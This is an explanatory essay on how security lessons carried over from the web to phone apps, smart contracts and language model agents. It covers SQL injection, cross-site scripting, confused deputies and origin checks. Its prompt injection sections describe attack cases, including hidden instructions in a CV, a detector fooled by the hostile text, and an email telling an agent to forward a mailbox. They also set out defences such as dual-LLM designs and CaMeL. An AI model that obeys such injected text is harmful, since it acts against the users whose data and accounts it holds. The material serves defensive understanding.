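# How far security lessons transfer between computing platforms: from the web to phones, smart contracts and language model agents

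## Threat models, three platform moves, and how to judge a transfer

A computing platform is the environment a program runs in and depends on, such as a web browser, a phone's operating system or a blockchain. The platform limits what programs may do, how people obtain them and who can change them later. In a platform move, software and its users shift from one kind of platform to another, and the people who defend the software bring along what they learned on the old one. Much of that knowledge still applies, but some of it fails, often because it relied on a feature of the old platform that nobody had thought to write down.

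Software has made three moves since 2008 that are large enough to compare. It went from the browser to phone apps, then to smart contracts (programs stored on a blockchain that hold and move money according to their code), and then to language model agents (language models that call tools in a loop to reach a goal). To judge which security lessons survived each move, we first need a way to write down what the defenders assumed.

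### What a threat model contains

A threat model states what defenders want to protect, from whom, what the attacker can do, and which parts of the system they trust. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), which advises people who write Internet standards, says a threat model should identify the threats that matter and explicitly rule others out of scope. Some threats have to be ruled out because an attacker with enough determination and resources can beat nearly any system. The document's own model of the Internet excludes a great deal by assuming that the computers at both ends of a connection have not been compromised. It gives the attacker almost complete control of everything in between, including the power to read, delete, alter and forge messages. *Internet Threat Model Evolution* (Arkko and Farrell, 2020) re-examined those choices.

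A bank with a website wants to protect its customers' money, passwords and account records. It expects attackers on the network, and it expects some customers to have a hostile website open in another tab. It trusts its own servers, the customer's computer and the browser. The browser checks that the server really belongs to the bank, and its same-origin policy stops the page in the other tab from reading the account page. The bank relies heavily on these protections but wrote none of the code for them. MDN's *Threat modeling*, a guide for web developers, lists dependencies as one part of a threat model, and the browser's protections belong there.

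The list also includes trust boundaries, the lines where parties with different privileges or responsibilities meet. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the web standards body's security group, recommends sketching a system's main flow first and then adding these boundaries, because threats often appear where something crosses one. In its example, a customer approves a payment of 10 dollars on the screen, and a dishonest merchant later claims that the approval was for 100. What the customer saw differs from what reached the bank, even though nobody has broken into anything.

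Now the bank ships a phone app with the same features.

| Part of the threat model | Bank's website | Same bank's phone app |
|---|---|---|
| What to protect | Money, passwords, account records | The same, plus whatever the app stores on the phone |
| From whom | Network attackers, hostile websites | Also whoever picks up the phone, and the makers of other apps on it |
| What the attacker can do | Alter traffic, serve a hostile page | Also hold the device, imitate the bank's login screen or read the real one |
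| What the bank trusts | Its servers, the customer's computer, the browser | Its servers, the phone's operating system, its own app code |

Most of the additions follow *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019), an account of Android by people who work on it at Google. People lose their phones, have them stolen, and routinely connect them to unknown networks. Android lets users install code from any source, so a hostile program may run alongside a banking app. The model also covers an unlocked phone in the hands of someone the owner knows, such as an abusive partner.

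The change in the table's last row is easier to miss. Without a browser, the app's own code may now decide how to check the bank's certificate, the file a server uses to prove its identity. Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues, in *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (2012), found this check broken in many security-critical programs outside the browser. They included Chase's Android banking app, but PNF Software, in *Bad Java decompilation means erroneous statement in research paper*, blamed that finding on a decompiler's error. The Chase case is best left open, and the wider pattern does not depend on it. Trummer and Dalvi, in *The Savage Curtain* (2015), found the same failure in many popular apps and complained that companies writing their own checks had thrown away decades of experience with browser flaws.

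W3C advises treating each assumption as a possible source of threats and asking what happens if it is false. A bank that had written down "the browser checks the certificate" would have known to ask what checks it in the app.

### The three moves

The move to phone apps began in 2008, when Apple opened its App Store in July and the first Android phone was announced on 23 September. *Learning from Ourselves* (McDaniel, 2016), a keynote talk on mobile security, dated the era from that announcement and listed what had seemed different at the start: many people had once shared one machine, but now one person carried several, and the new devices were always on, necessarily held financial and personal secrets, and ran software from largely unknown developers. *SoK* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2016), a survey of Android security research, put the number of developer accounts with apps in Google's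 store at roughly 460,000. Phone apps still relied heavily on the web. By the survey's figures, 85 percent of the free apps in the store embedded web content, which exposed the new platform directly to browser flaws.

Smart contracts became a platform for general software on 30 July 2015, when the Ethereum blockchain went live. Nick Szabo had named the idea in the 1990s, and Bitcoin had allowed simple conditions on payments since 2009, but Ethereum let anyone publish almost any kind of program and put money under its control. Anyone can inspect the published code and call its public functions, including from another program written for the purpose. The developers usually cannot change the code after publishing it. A programming error on a bank's website may expose or corrupt records, and staff can often reverse a bad payment. An error in a smart contract can pay the money out directly, and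 there may be nobody who can reverse the payment.

Language model agents have no single launch date, but 2023 is a fair choice. In March OpenAI connected ChatGPT to outside services through plugins, hobbyists then built programs such as Auto-GPT that ran a model in a loop, and in June OpenAI gave developers a standard way to have its models call functions. Third-party additions followed, including skills, which are packages that give an agent a new ability, and servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024 as a common way to connect tools. This platform differs from the others in its context, which is all the text the model reads at one step: its instructions, the user's request and whatever its tools have returned. Text from a stranger's web page can therefore influence what the agent does next with the user's files and accounts. Prompt injection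 occurs when the model follows such text as though it were an instruction.

### Four principles from 1975

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) addressed the problem of one computer shared by many users who did not trust each other, long before any of these platforms existed. Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so the paper collected eight design principles from experience. Four of them come up repeatedly on later platforms.

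Least privilege means giving every program and user only the privileges they need for the job. This limits the damage an accident can do and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

Under fail-safe defaults, access is denied unless a rule allows it. The argument for this is that mistakes are easier to notice. If a designer forgets to permit something, a legitimate user is refused and complains, whereas a system that allows access by default keeps working normally when the designer forgets to forbid something, so nobody notices until an attacker does.

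Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, during start-up and recovery as well as in ordinary use. It requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. It also makes reusing the result of an earlier check suspect, because someone may have withdrawn the permission since.

Separation of privilege means requiring two keys, held by different people or programs, so that an attacker who fools one keyholder still does not gain access. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way.

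Saltzer and Schroeder treated a violation of these principles as a reason for a careful second look, which might show that no harm follows. Smith (2012), reviewing the list after writing a security textbook, judged that least privilege, fail-safe defaults and separation of privilege still thrived but that complete mediation had faded. On a modern network, firewalls, spam filters and antivirus products share the decision about what to allow, and none of them has enough information to make it alone. But a phone's operating system can still check an app's access to the camera, so complete mediation may remain more useful on some platforms than Smith's review suggests.

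### The compiler that overwrote the bills

A program can pass its access checks and still do harm. The standard example comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy described it as a nearly true story with inessential details changed. It took place in about 1977 at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about use of the programming language in a SYSX file, so Tymshare gave it permission to write in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the output overwrote the billing records.

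Hardy considered the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write to other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse SYSX by name, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some people had a legitimate right to put output in SYSX. It could refuse only the billing file, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler for each new one. The output code was correct until someone granted the licence, and finding the problem beforehand would have meant examining every place where the compiler wrote a file.

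Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. The customer lent it some by running it, and the company had given it more for the statistics. The compiler's requests to open files did not specify which authority to use. The term "confused deputy" therefore refers to a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on behalf of a person who lacks it.

Least privilege would have helped only partly. If the compiler had held a licence for the statistics file alone, the billing records would have survived, but a customer could still have named the statistics file and erased it. Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler declare which of its two authorities it was using. Some programs soon needed more than two, and resources other than files also needed protection. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both identify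 an object and carry permission to use it. The customer gives the compiler a token for the output file, the company gives it another for the statistics file, and a file name alone no longer opens a file.

### Judging what carried over

Confused deputies turned up again on Android, three decades later, in apps that performed sensitive actions for other apps without checking who was asking. To say how far such a flaw "transferred" takes a more careful comparison than noticing the resemblance, and Acar and colleagues supply the nearest thing to a method. They started from more than a hundred papers on Android security and chose representative ones. They then compared Android with conventional software on seven points:

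- control of access to resources
- sharing of functions between programs
- distribution
- software engineering
- kinds of programming error
- reliance on web services
- updates

For each problem area, they asked who had caused it, who could fix it and what powers an attacker needed for the published attacks. They sorted the problems into those that were new with Android, those it made worse, and those it lessened or solved.

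Overall, the survey called Android "a story of both victory and defeat". Central app stores had worked well against malware and piracy. Building apps from web technology had problems at first but later improved. Permission dialogs had failed, and the survey recommended dropping them from future systems.

Sorting problems this way leaves out flaws that come back about as bad as before. For example, the survey itself reports that app developers repeated mistakes already known from web applications in browsers. Adding this outcome gives four verdicts. Each applies to a vulnerability class, which is a group of flaws that share a root cause.

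| Verdict | What happened to the vulnerability class | Example from Android |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring | It returned with much the same force | Known web flaws in apps that embed web pages |
| Worsened | It returned and was easier to exploit, more harmful or harder to fix | Advertising code that inherits all the privileges of the app around it |
| Eased | The platform removed it or made it less serious | Malware from scattered download sites |
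| New | Its cause is a feature the old platform lacked | An app that asks in advance for permissions found only in the next version of the system |

Acar and colleagues deliberately selected problems that were unique to Android or worse there, so the share of new and worsened flaws in their survey can't be used to estimate the share among all flaws. They also compared Android mostly with desktop software. Central stores are an improvement on downloading installers from strange websites, but much less clearly an improvement on web pages, which need no installation. The survey's verdicts on whole areas can also be too broad. McDaniel, who co-wrote the survey, told an audience in May 2016 that it was a myth that app markets provide security, though he granted that they can catch some malware and deliver fixes quickly. His view is compatible with the survey's verdict of "eased" if that verdict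 covers the spread of known malware but not the safety of apps in general.

Flaws, principles and particular defences need to be distinguished, because one can carry over to a new platform while another does not. In the Android confused deputies, both the flaw and the principle that would have prevented many of them carried over. The survey traces the problem largely to components that were open to other apps unless the developer closed them. This plainly breached fail-safe defaults, a principle that was already known but not applied in the product.

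Defences are the least portable of the three, since each one relies on something the platform provides. Mandatory access control, in which a central policy overrides the choices of individual programs, moved from desktop systems to Android after difficult engineering work. Antivirus software transferred less well. It had depended on broad access to the machine, but Android, in keeping with least privilege, gives a security app no more privileges than any other third-party app. The studies that Acar and colleagues reviewed put detection rates on Android between 54.7 and 79.6 percent, and one of them concluded that such apps need platform support to do better.

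## Data mistaken for instructions

Many programs build a command by combining text the programmer wrote with a value supplied by someone else. If the software that receives the command cannot tell them apart, the value can change what the command does. This type of flaw is called injection. The best understood example is SQL injection, named after the language programs use to query databases.

### A surname that breaks a query

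Suppose a library's website lets visitors search for books by author. A visitor types a surname, and the site's code pastes it between quotation marks in a ready-made query:

```
SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'Austen'
```

The database takes the quotation marks as the limits of a piece of text, looks for rows whose author column holds that text, and returns the titles. The next visitor searches for O'Brien:

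```
SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'O'Brien'
```

The apostrophe in the name closes the text early. The database treats O as the author's name and the letters after the apostrophe as part of the command. Those letters aren't valid SQL, so the search fails with an error. This visitor changed the structure of the query by accident, but someone who knows SQL can choose the remaining characters so that they form a valid command. The database then runs a query the programmer never wrote, with all the access the website has, which makes the website a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler.

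A parameterised query leaves a slot where the value will go:

```
SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = ?
```

The program sends this text first. The database works out its structure, which is one table, one column to return and one comparison with the right-hand side still empty. Only then does the program supply O'Brien for the slot. The database has already finished interpreting the command, so the apostrophe is just the second character of a name. The same goes for any other value, however cunning, and the programmer doesn't need a list of dangerous characters. (Some database libraries imitate this by quoting the value themselves. That is safer than leaving the quoting to each programmer, but it depends on the library getting it right.)

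A slot can hold only a value, not a table name or a sort order, so a site that lets visitors choose either one still has to build part of the command as text.

This remedy appeared in the first public account of the flaw. *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* by rain.forest.puppy (1998), published in the hacker magazine Phrack on 25 December 1998, explained how visitors to a website could add their own commands to its database queries. eSecurity Planet's *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?* (2013) identifies the author as Jeff Forristal and the article as the first public discussion of the problem. The Phrack article advised programmers to put quotation marks around text, to double any quotation marks inside it, and to check that numbers contained only digits. It said the best option was to pass the visitor's input as parameters to procedures stored on the database server. According to the article,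 Microsoft had been warned before publication and had replied that there was no problem.

Criminals were also slow to exploit the flaw. Eleven years later, Tom Cross of IBM's X-Force research group told eWeek (2009) that criminals had worked out how to exploit it broadly only in the previous year and a half. Website owners therefore had roughly a decade when both the flaw and a good remedy were public, and many of them did not use the remedy.

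### Rare in websites, second in the catalogue

SQL injection peaked around 2010, according to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on computer security. The post says that a decade of breaches then led to better defaults, and that the flaw is "now rarely seen in websites".

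The latest ranking of software weaknesses seems to contradict this. SQL injection ranks second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before. MITRE is the non-profit organisation that runs the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of weakness types. According to its *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), MITRE based the ranking on 39,080 records of individual published vulnerabilities, and the number of records for SQL injection had risen by almost 1,000 in a year. MITRE attributes such rises partly to growth in records of every kind and partly to gaps in the previous year's data.

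Even a real rise would not refute David C, because a record usually describes a flaw in a product that many people install, such as an add-on for website software. A flaw in the code of one company's own website seldom gets a record. A thousand new records could come from a thousand obscure add-ons while most large websites stayed free of such flaws.

*The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), from the web security foundation OWASP, uses test data on more than 2.8 million applications to measure what share had each weakness at least once. Injection as a whole fell from third place to fifth, and OWASP describes SQL injection as "low frequency/high impact". In *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), testers at the security firm NVISO attribute this to frameworks that now handle database access for programmers, so introducing the flaw almost takes extra effort.

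David C's remark therefore holds up as a claim about the share of websites with the flaw, but the flaw has not disappeared. MITRE also counts how many records in each class appear in a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used, and SQL injection has four. A similar flaw, in which a program pastes input into an operating system command, has twenty, though it ranks only ninth. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection when programmers use them properly, but many didn't do so until frameworks made them the easy choice.

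### Web pages inside phone apps

Cross-site scripting, which is first in MITRE's ranking, is the same confusion in a browser instead of a database. A web page is one long string that mixes text, layout and JavaScript code. If a site pastes a visitor's comment into the page, the browser can't distinguish the comment from the site's own material, so any script in the comment runs in the browser of everyone who reads it. The same-origin policy doesn't stop the script, because it comes from the right website. The fix also resembles the parameterised query. The site either displays the comment with a function that treats it purely as text, or encodes the special characters so that the browser treats them as text.

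An app written in a phone's own programming language, such as Java on Android, doesn't have this problem when it displays text. But many developers wanted a single app to run on every kind of phone, so they built it from web pages. PhoneGap, a popular framework for this, put the pages in an embedded browser and gave their JavaScript a bridge to the phone's functions.

Cross-site scripting carried over from the web to phone apps built with HTML5, and Jin, Hu and colleagues (2014) found in *Code Injection Attacks on HTML5-based Mobile Apps* that it was worse there. A hostile script on the web has to reach its victim through a website, but an app may also take in text from barcodes, text messages, contact lists, the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks and the title fields of music files, any of which can carry a script. The script can also do more once it runs. A browser normally confines a script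 to the page, while the bridge in PhoneGap, a framework for building these apps, lets it use any phone function the app has permission to use.

The researchers demonstrated this on pic2shop, a barcode scanner with between 100,000 and 500,000 downloads on Android alone. The app displayed whatever a scanned barcode contained as web content. They scanned a barcode they had made, put the phone in a pocket and walked around the campus while the phone kept sending them its location. The app had the same flaw on iPhones and Windows phones.

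To find out how common the problem was, they wrote a tool that looks for a path from an outside source of text to an unsafe display function. They ran it on 15,510 PhoneGap apps from Google's store. It flagged 478, about 3 percent, and checking by hand showed that 2.30 percent of those were false alarms. The figure covers only PhoneGap apps, so the share among all Android apps was presumably much smaller. For PhoneGap apps, the figure may be too low, because the tool could find only the kinds of path they had defined.

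A companion study with the same main title, by Jin, Luo and colleagues (2014), helps explain how so many developers made the mistake. Among 764 PhoneGap apps, 16.36 percent used a display function that runs scripts hidden in its input, while only 4.19 percent used the counterpart that shows plain text. As with parameterised queries, the safe option was available, but programmers had to know to choose it.

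The same study shows why apps written in a phone's own language were immune. A barcode can contain Java code, but a Java app is unlikely to run it by mistake. When the researchers gave a Wi-Fi network a name that contained a script, a scanner app written in Java displayed the whole name as text. The move to phones therefore worsened this class of vulnerability in apps built with the web's languages, which still confused text with code, and eased it in the others.

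Smart contracts largely avoided this flaw for the same reason Java apps did. A developer compiles an Ethereum contract into machine instructions before publishing it. A caller then names one of the contract's functions and supplies values in a fixed layout, with a set number of bytes for each address or amount. The contract contains no SQL interpreter or JavaScript engine that could run part of a value as a command. A badly chosen amount may still cause an arithmetic error, which is a different class of flaw.

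Smart contracts can still mistake data for instructions. Some take bytes from a caller and pass them on as a call to another contract. Most people also reach contracts through ordinary websites, which can have all the usual web flaws. Within the contracts themselves, though, the verdict is "eased".

### How prompt injection got its name

Programs built on language models went back to simply pasting instructions and user input together in one string. In 2022 a developer who wanted a translation service could write a request to translate the following text into French, add the user's text, and send the result to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. On 11 September that year, Riley Goodside showed publicly that if the user's text asked for something else, the model might do that instead of translating the text.

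The software developer Simon Willison named the problem the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), which called SQL injection the obvious parallel and showed the two kinds of string-joining together. Hackaday (2022) repeated the comparison within the week. By then, a recruitment start-up had released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and users had quickly got it to announce that it would overthrow the president.

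The analogy also suggested a fix. Willison hoped for something like a parameterised prompt, in which the developer would send instructions and data separately and the model would treat them differently. A reader pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already accepted an "instruction" and an "input" as separate parameters, but text in the input could still override the instruction. Goodside tried an older programming remedy, quoting the user's text and escaping the special characters, and somebody found a way around that too.

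Separate parameters protect a database because the database keeps them separate while it runs the query. GPT-3's interface also had separate boxes, but using them did not reliably change how the model treated their contents. Four days after coining the term "prompt injection", Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, contrasted it with SQL injection and cross-site scripting, both of which have known fixes. In April 2023 Willison added a note to the post that had introduced the term, saying that parameterised prompts looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current design of language models.

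Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, separate prompt injection from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety rules. They call prompt injection indirect when the hostile text arrives in outside material, such as an email or a tool result. The indirect form is more serious for agents because the attacker needs no access to them.

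Their survey also covers how SQL injection itself can return. Suppose the library lets visitors ask for books in plain English and has a language model write the query. A parameterised query is no longer enough to prevent injection, because the visitor's words now influence the structure of the command as well as the value in the slot. Applying least privilege again, the library would do better to give the model a database account that can only read the list of books.

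### The NCSC's case against the comparison

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, published the post on 8 December 2025. He reports that many colleagues with experience in web security assume prompt injection is conceptually similar to SQL injection. He calls the comparison dangerous because people who accept it will expect a fix as good as the one for SQL injection.

In SQL, an instruction is something the database engine carries out, and data is something it stores or uses in a query. The engine handles the two differently, so a defence can enforce the difference. Browsers also process scripts and text differently. A language model receives its whole context, including any text from a stranger's web page, as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It never settles the structure of its task before the values are filled in, so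 a parameterised prompt would have nothing to fix in advance. David C concludes that programmers may never be able to fully mitigate prompt injection the way they can SQL injection.

The post gives the example of a system for recruiters. The developer instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements, and the system adds each candidate's CV as data. One candidate has added an instruction to approve the CV for interview, in text that human readers can't see. The model receives this text with the rest of the CV and may act on it.

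A database can compare O'Brien with a column of names without regard to what the name means, but the recruiter's system is useless unless the meaning of the CV affects the score, a difference the post doesn't dwell on. The model should take account of the candidate's ten years of experience and ignore the hidden sentence, but both are English text in the same file.

David C would rather describe a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair a classical confused deputy, as Hardy did with capabilities. On this view a language model remains confusable whatever they do, and the sensible course is to limit the harm that a confused one can cause. The post recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Nobody would give a random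 stranger the power to send mail from their account, so a model that is reading mail from random strangers shouldn't have that power either. If the remaining risk is still too high, the post says, the job may not be a good one for a language model. (Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* went a good deal further and reported that most authorities see giving up language models as the only way to avoid the problem.)

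I find the mechanism persuasive and the forecast less so.

A database separates data from commands by a rule in its code, while a language model relies on a learned tendency, and nobody can list in advance the cases where that tendency will fail. Injection has therefore become a worse problem with the move to agents, which have no such rule to prevent it. It is still unclear how reliably training can teach a model to predict the right tokens after a hostile document, and David C writes only that a lasting problem is "very possible".

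### Teaching the model to tell them apart

One response is to strengthen the tendency by training the model on examples in which a low-ranking text, such as a web page, conflicts with a higher-ranking one, such as the user's request, and rewarding it for following the higher-ranking one. Developers can also mark outside text, by wrapping it in tags or altering it in some recognisable way, so that the model has a cue to its source. David C cites work at Microsoft which found that marking makes injection harder.

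Another approach is to have a second model look for injected instructions. In an example from Willison's first post, this failed because the hostile text also contained a message for the detector, which then reported that nothing was wrong. Lists of forbidden phrases work even less well, because an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways.

Each of these methods can lower the number of successful attacks, but they still rely on the model to distinguish instructions from data. The tags around a document are more tokens in the same sequence, and they work only if the model has learned to treat the text inside them as data. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) classes both model training and filters as heuristic defences that give no guarantee. Such defences generally do worse against attackers who study them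 and adapt than against a fixed set of test attacks.

How much a missing guarantee matters depends on what the agent can do. Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, is suspicious of products that advertise catching 95 percent of attacks, because in web security "95% is very much a failing grade". A spam filter with that catch rate would be useful, since the occasional message that gets through does little damage. The same rate would not be enough to protect an agent with access to someone's bank account, because the attacker can keep sending messages and needs only one to work.

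### Keeping untrusted text away from the controls

The alternative is to accept that the model can be fooled and build the separation between data and instructions into the ordinary software around it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, the text must be unable to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

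| Design | How it limits untrusted text | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Nothing by way of those results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | Change the contents of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
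| Dual LLM | The model with tools never reads outside text, and a second model without tools reads it instead | Make the second model return a wrong value |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and, where needed, models without tools | Change the values that the program works with |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the earlier step, such as a database search |

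Willison had proposed the dual-LLM design in April 2023. It leaves a gap that the table's last column only partly shows. The second model has no tools, so hostile text in a document can't make it send anything. But if its job is to find an email address in that document, the text can make it return the attacker's address, and the first model will then send the email there.

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, was built to deal with such cases. It is an example of the code-then-execute design, with a check added on where each value came from. TechSpot gives an outline of its parts. Take a user who asks an agent to send Monday's meeting notes to the address in Bob's last email:

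1. A planning model reads the request. It does not read any emails or documents. It writes a short program in a cut-down version of the Python language: fetch Bob's last email, find the address in it, fetch the notes, send the notes to the address.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it under a name. The planning model can refer to the name but never receives the contents.
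3. To find the address, the interpreter hands the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools and no memory. That model returns an address.
4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from. It knows that the address came out of an email and that the notes came from the user's files.
5. Before it sends anything, the interpreter checks whether the action would use values from a doubtful source. Here it would, so the interpreter can block the email or ask the user to confirm the address.

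If Bob's email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, the planning model never receives it. The quarantined model processes the instruction but cannot forward anything. At most, it can return the stranger's address, which step 5 is meant to catch.

This design applies the idea of the parameterised query to the agent as a whole, though not to the model inside it. The program corresponds to the query, with its structure fixed before any outside text arrives, and the quarantined model's answers correspond to the values in the slots. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed the design after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress" towards a robust solution.

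A later mathematical analysis, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), finds that when an agent is split into two models in this way, an injection cannot add a tool call to the plan. It can only cause a wrong answer, which the plan then uses. That can be enough to leak a secret. In one of the paper's examples, the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply, which the plan then sends. Records of where data came from, like CaMeL's, let a monitor deal with that example.

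Tracking only the flow of data doesn't protect every plan. Suppose a program takes one action if the quarantined model answers 1 and another if it answers 0. An injection can make the answer depend on what the private notes contain. Anyone who can observe which action the agent took then learns something about the notes, even though no private text was sent. To prevent this leak, the system also has to track which values influenced the program's choices.

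### What the separation costs

The planning model has to write its program before it knows what the documents contain. That works for sending notes to Bob, but it works badly when a user wants the agent to read a list of tasks in a shared document and carry them out, because the outside text is then supposed to determine the actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, and their designs deliberately prevent an agent from taking on arbitrary tasks.

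*APPA* (2026) points out that agents often need to read unvetted or confidential material in the middle of a job, and that in a system that tracks the origins of data, doing so can permanently disable the tools they need afterwards. It proposes doing the reading in a separate branch of the agent's work, which can return only an answer in a form that the main branch fixed beforehand. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep working across many requests, similarly has a model with no tools do the reading and restricts the form of its reply.

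*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) measures how much such checks reduce an agent's usefulness, using a system called FlowSeal that takes decisions about releasing private data away from the model. It reports that between 0 and 3.3 percent of the private items leaked, while the agent completed 72.4 percent of its legitimate tasks, compared with 75.9 percent for the best-scoring alternative. That difference of 3.5 percentage points is a modest loss for many uses, but the tests concerned people trying to extract private data, and the loss could well differ for agents that browse the web or write software.

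These designs are techniques for developers, and Willison regrets that neither CaMeL nor the six patterns help end users.

Even careful design only partly solves the recruiter's problem. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use CV screening as a case study and suggest the map-reduce and dual-LLM designs for it. If a separate model without tools scores each CV, a sentence hidden in one CV can't trigger an email or lower a rival's score, but it can still raise the score of its own CV. The developer could remove any text that a human reader wouldn't see, but that wouldn't stop instructions written in visible text.

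## Protections the browser enforced and later platforms lost

Programmers had to choose parameterised queries, but the browser provided other protections whether or not a website's programmers had heard of them. The bank's website relied on two, the same-origin policy and the browser's check of the server's certificate. Software that moved out of the browser lost both. It still appeared to work, so companies, including some very large ones, released products with the flaws that these protections had guarded against.

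### What the same-origin policy covers

An origin is the combination of a web address's scheme (http or https), host name and port number. Two pages on a shop's site have different origins if only one uses https, only one has "www" at the start of its host name, or their port numbers differ. When a script requests data, the browser blocks access if the data comes from a different origin than the page the script runs in. Sites with different origins have to exchange data through channels made for the purpose, such as postMessage. A script using postMessage specifies which origin should receive its message. The browser delivers the message only to content from that origin and includes the sender's origin.

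The same-origin policy restricts reading data from other sites much more than sending requests to them. Any page can make the browser send a request to another site, because links, images and forms have always worked that way. The browser also attaches its cookies for the receiving site, including the one that shows the user has logged in. Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) exploits this by making the browser a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority. For example, a hostile page can make a visitor's browser submit a payment request to the visitor's bank, which carries it out because the request arrives with a valid login cookie. The attack works even though the hostile page can't read the bank's reply.

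The usual defence is a token. The bank puts a long random number in each form it sends out, and rejects any request that comes back without it. To learn the number, the hostile page would have to read the bank's form, which the same-origin policy forbids. The bank's programmers write the token check themselves, but it would be worthless without a rule they got from the browser for free. (Browsers now also withhold cookies from many requests that start on another site.)

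A variant called login CSRF signs the victim in to the attacker's account, so the attacker gets whatever the victim then enters.

### Phone messages without a sender

Phone systems also kept programs apart, but their designers had mainly considered resources on the phone itself. Android's permissions, for example, governed access to the camera, the contact list and the user's location. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2013) found in *Unauthorized Origin Crossing on Mobile Platforms* that nothing comparable to the same-origin policy protected an app's resources on the web, such as the user's Dropbox account.

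On Android, an app can send another app a message called an intent. On both Android and iPhones, an app can claim a URL scheme, such as "youtube", and the system opens that app whenever a web page or another app loads an address with that scheme. Many apps also display web pages in an embedded browser. None of these channels recorded who had created a message, so an app often couldn't tell where a request came from. A website that replied to an app also couldn't control which app received the reply.

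The researchers decompiled leading Android apps, watched the network traffic of their iPhone versions, and read the source code of the development kits that Facebook and Dropbox gave to other companies. They found five general weaknesses. They assumed the attacker had only a malicious app without dangerous permissions on Android, and only a hostile website on iPhones, since Apple vetted apps more strictly.

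Dropbox's Android app had private screens that only its own code could open. If a request arrived while the user was logged out, the app saved it, showed the login screen and carried it out afterwards. The saved request didn't show who had written it. Another app could therefore send a request for a private screen, and the Dropbox app would open it with its own permissions. One private screen also attached the user's login credential to a request without checking that the request was going to Dropbox. Together, the two mistakes gave the other app full access to the user's Dropbox account. Facebook's app saved requests in the same way and had the same weakness.

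On an iPhone, the attacker didn't need an app. PlainText, a text editor, stored its files in Dropbox and accepted a message telling it which account to use. A hostile page opened inside the Google Plus app could send PlainText the attacker's account details in such a message, and the user's text would then go to the attacker. This is login CSRF, but PlainText had no equivalent of postMessage that would have identified the sender as a web page.

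Wang and colleagues describe the attacks as unique to mobile platforms. The channels were new, but the web already had the underlying problem of requests that carry authority without a reliable record of who sent them. The problem is therefore better described as worsened than as new, particularly given how hard the companies found it to fix. Dropbox's security team called the saved-request feature "unfortunately also very useful for us" and began changing the app's architecture. Facebook learned of another of the flaws in September 2012, and in March 2013 it was still only planning to withdraw the feature in its next major release.

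The researchers' remedy, Morbs, added the missing origin label to the operating system. When an app or a web page creates a message, the system labels the message with its creator, and the app can't change the label. If a page displayed inside an app creates the message, the label names the page's website instead of the app. Apps and websites can give the system lists of the origins they will accept messages from and send messages to, and the system checks both lists before it delivers a message. A strict same-origin rule would have broken ordinary sharing between apps, so Morbs applied that rule by default only where a message between origins could never be legitimate, such as a request from one app to open another's private screen.

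| Flaw | What the company did or planned | Repair with Morbs |
|---|---|---|
| A saved request opens private screens (Dropbox and Facebook, Android) | Change the architecture of the apps | No change to the apps |
| Another app can collect Facebook login tokens (Android) | Withdraw the feature, which takes months | Facebook's server names the permitted app in its reply |
| A web page can link an app to an attacker's Dropbox account (iPhone) | Change the Dropbox apps and development kits | The development kit lists the Dropbox app as the only permitted sender |

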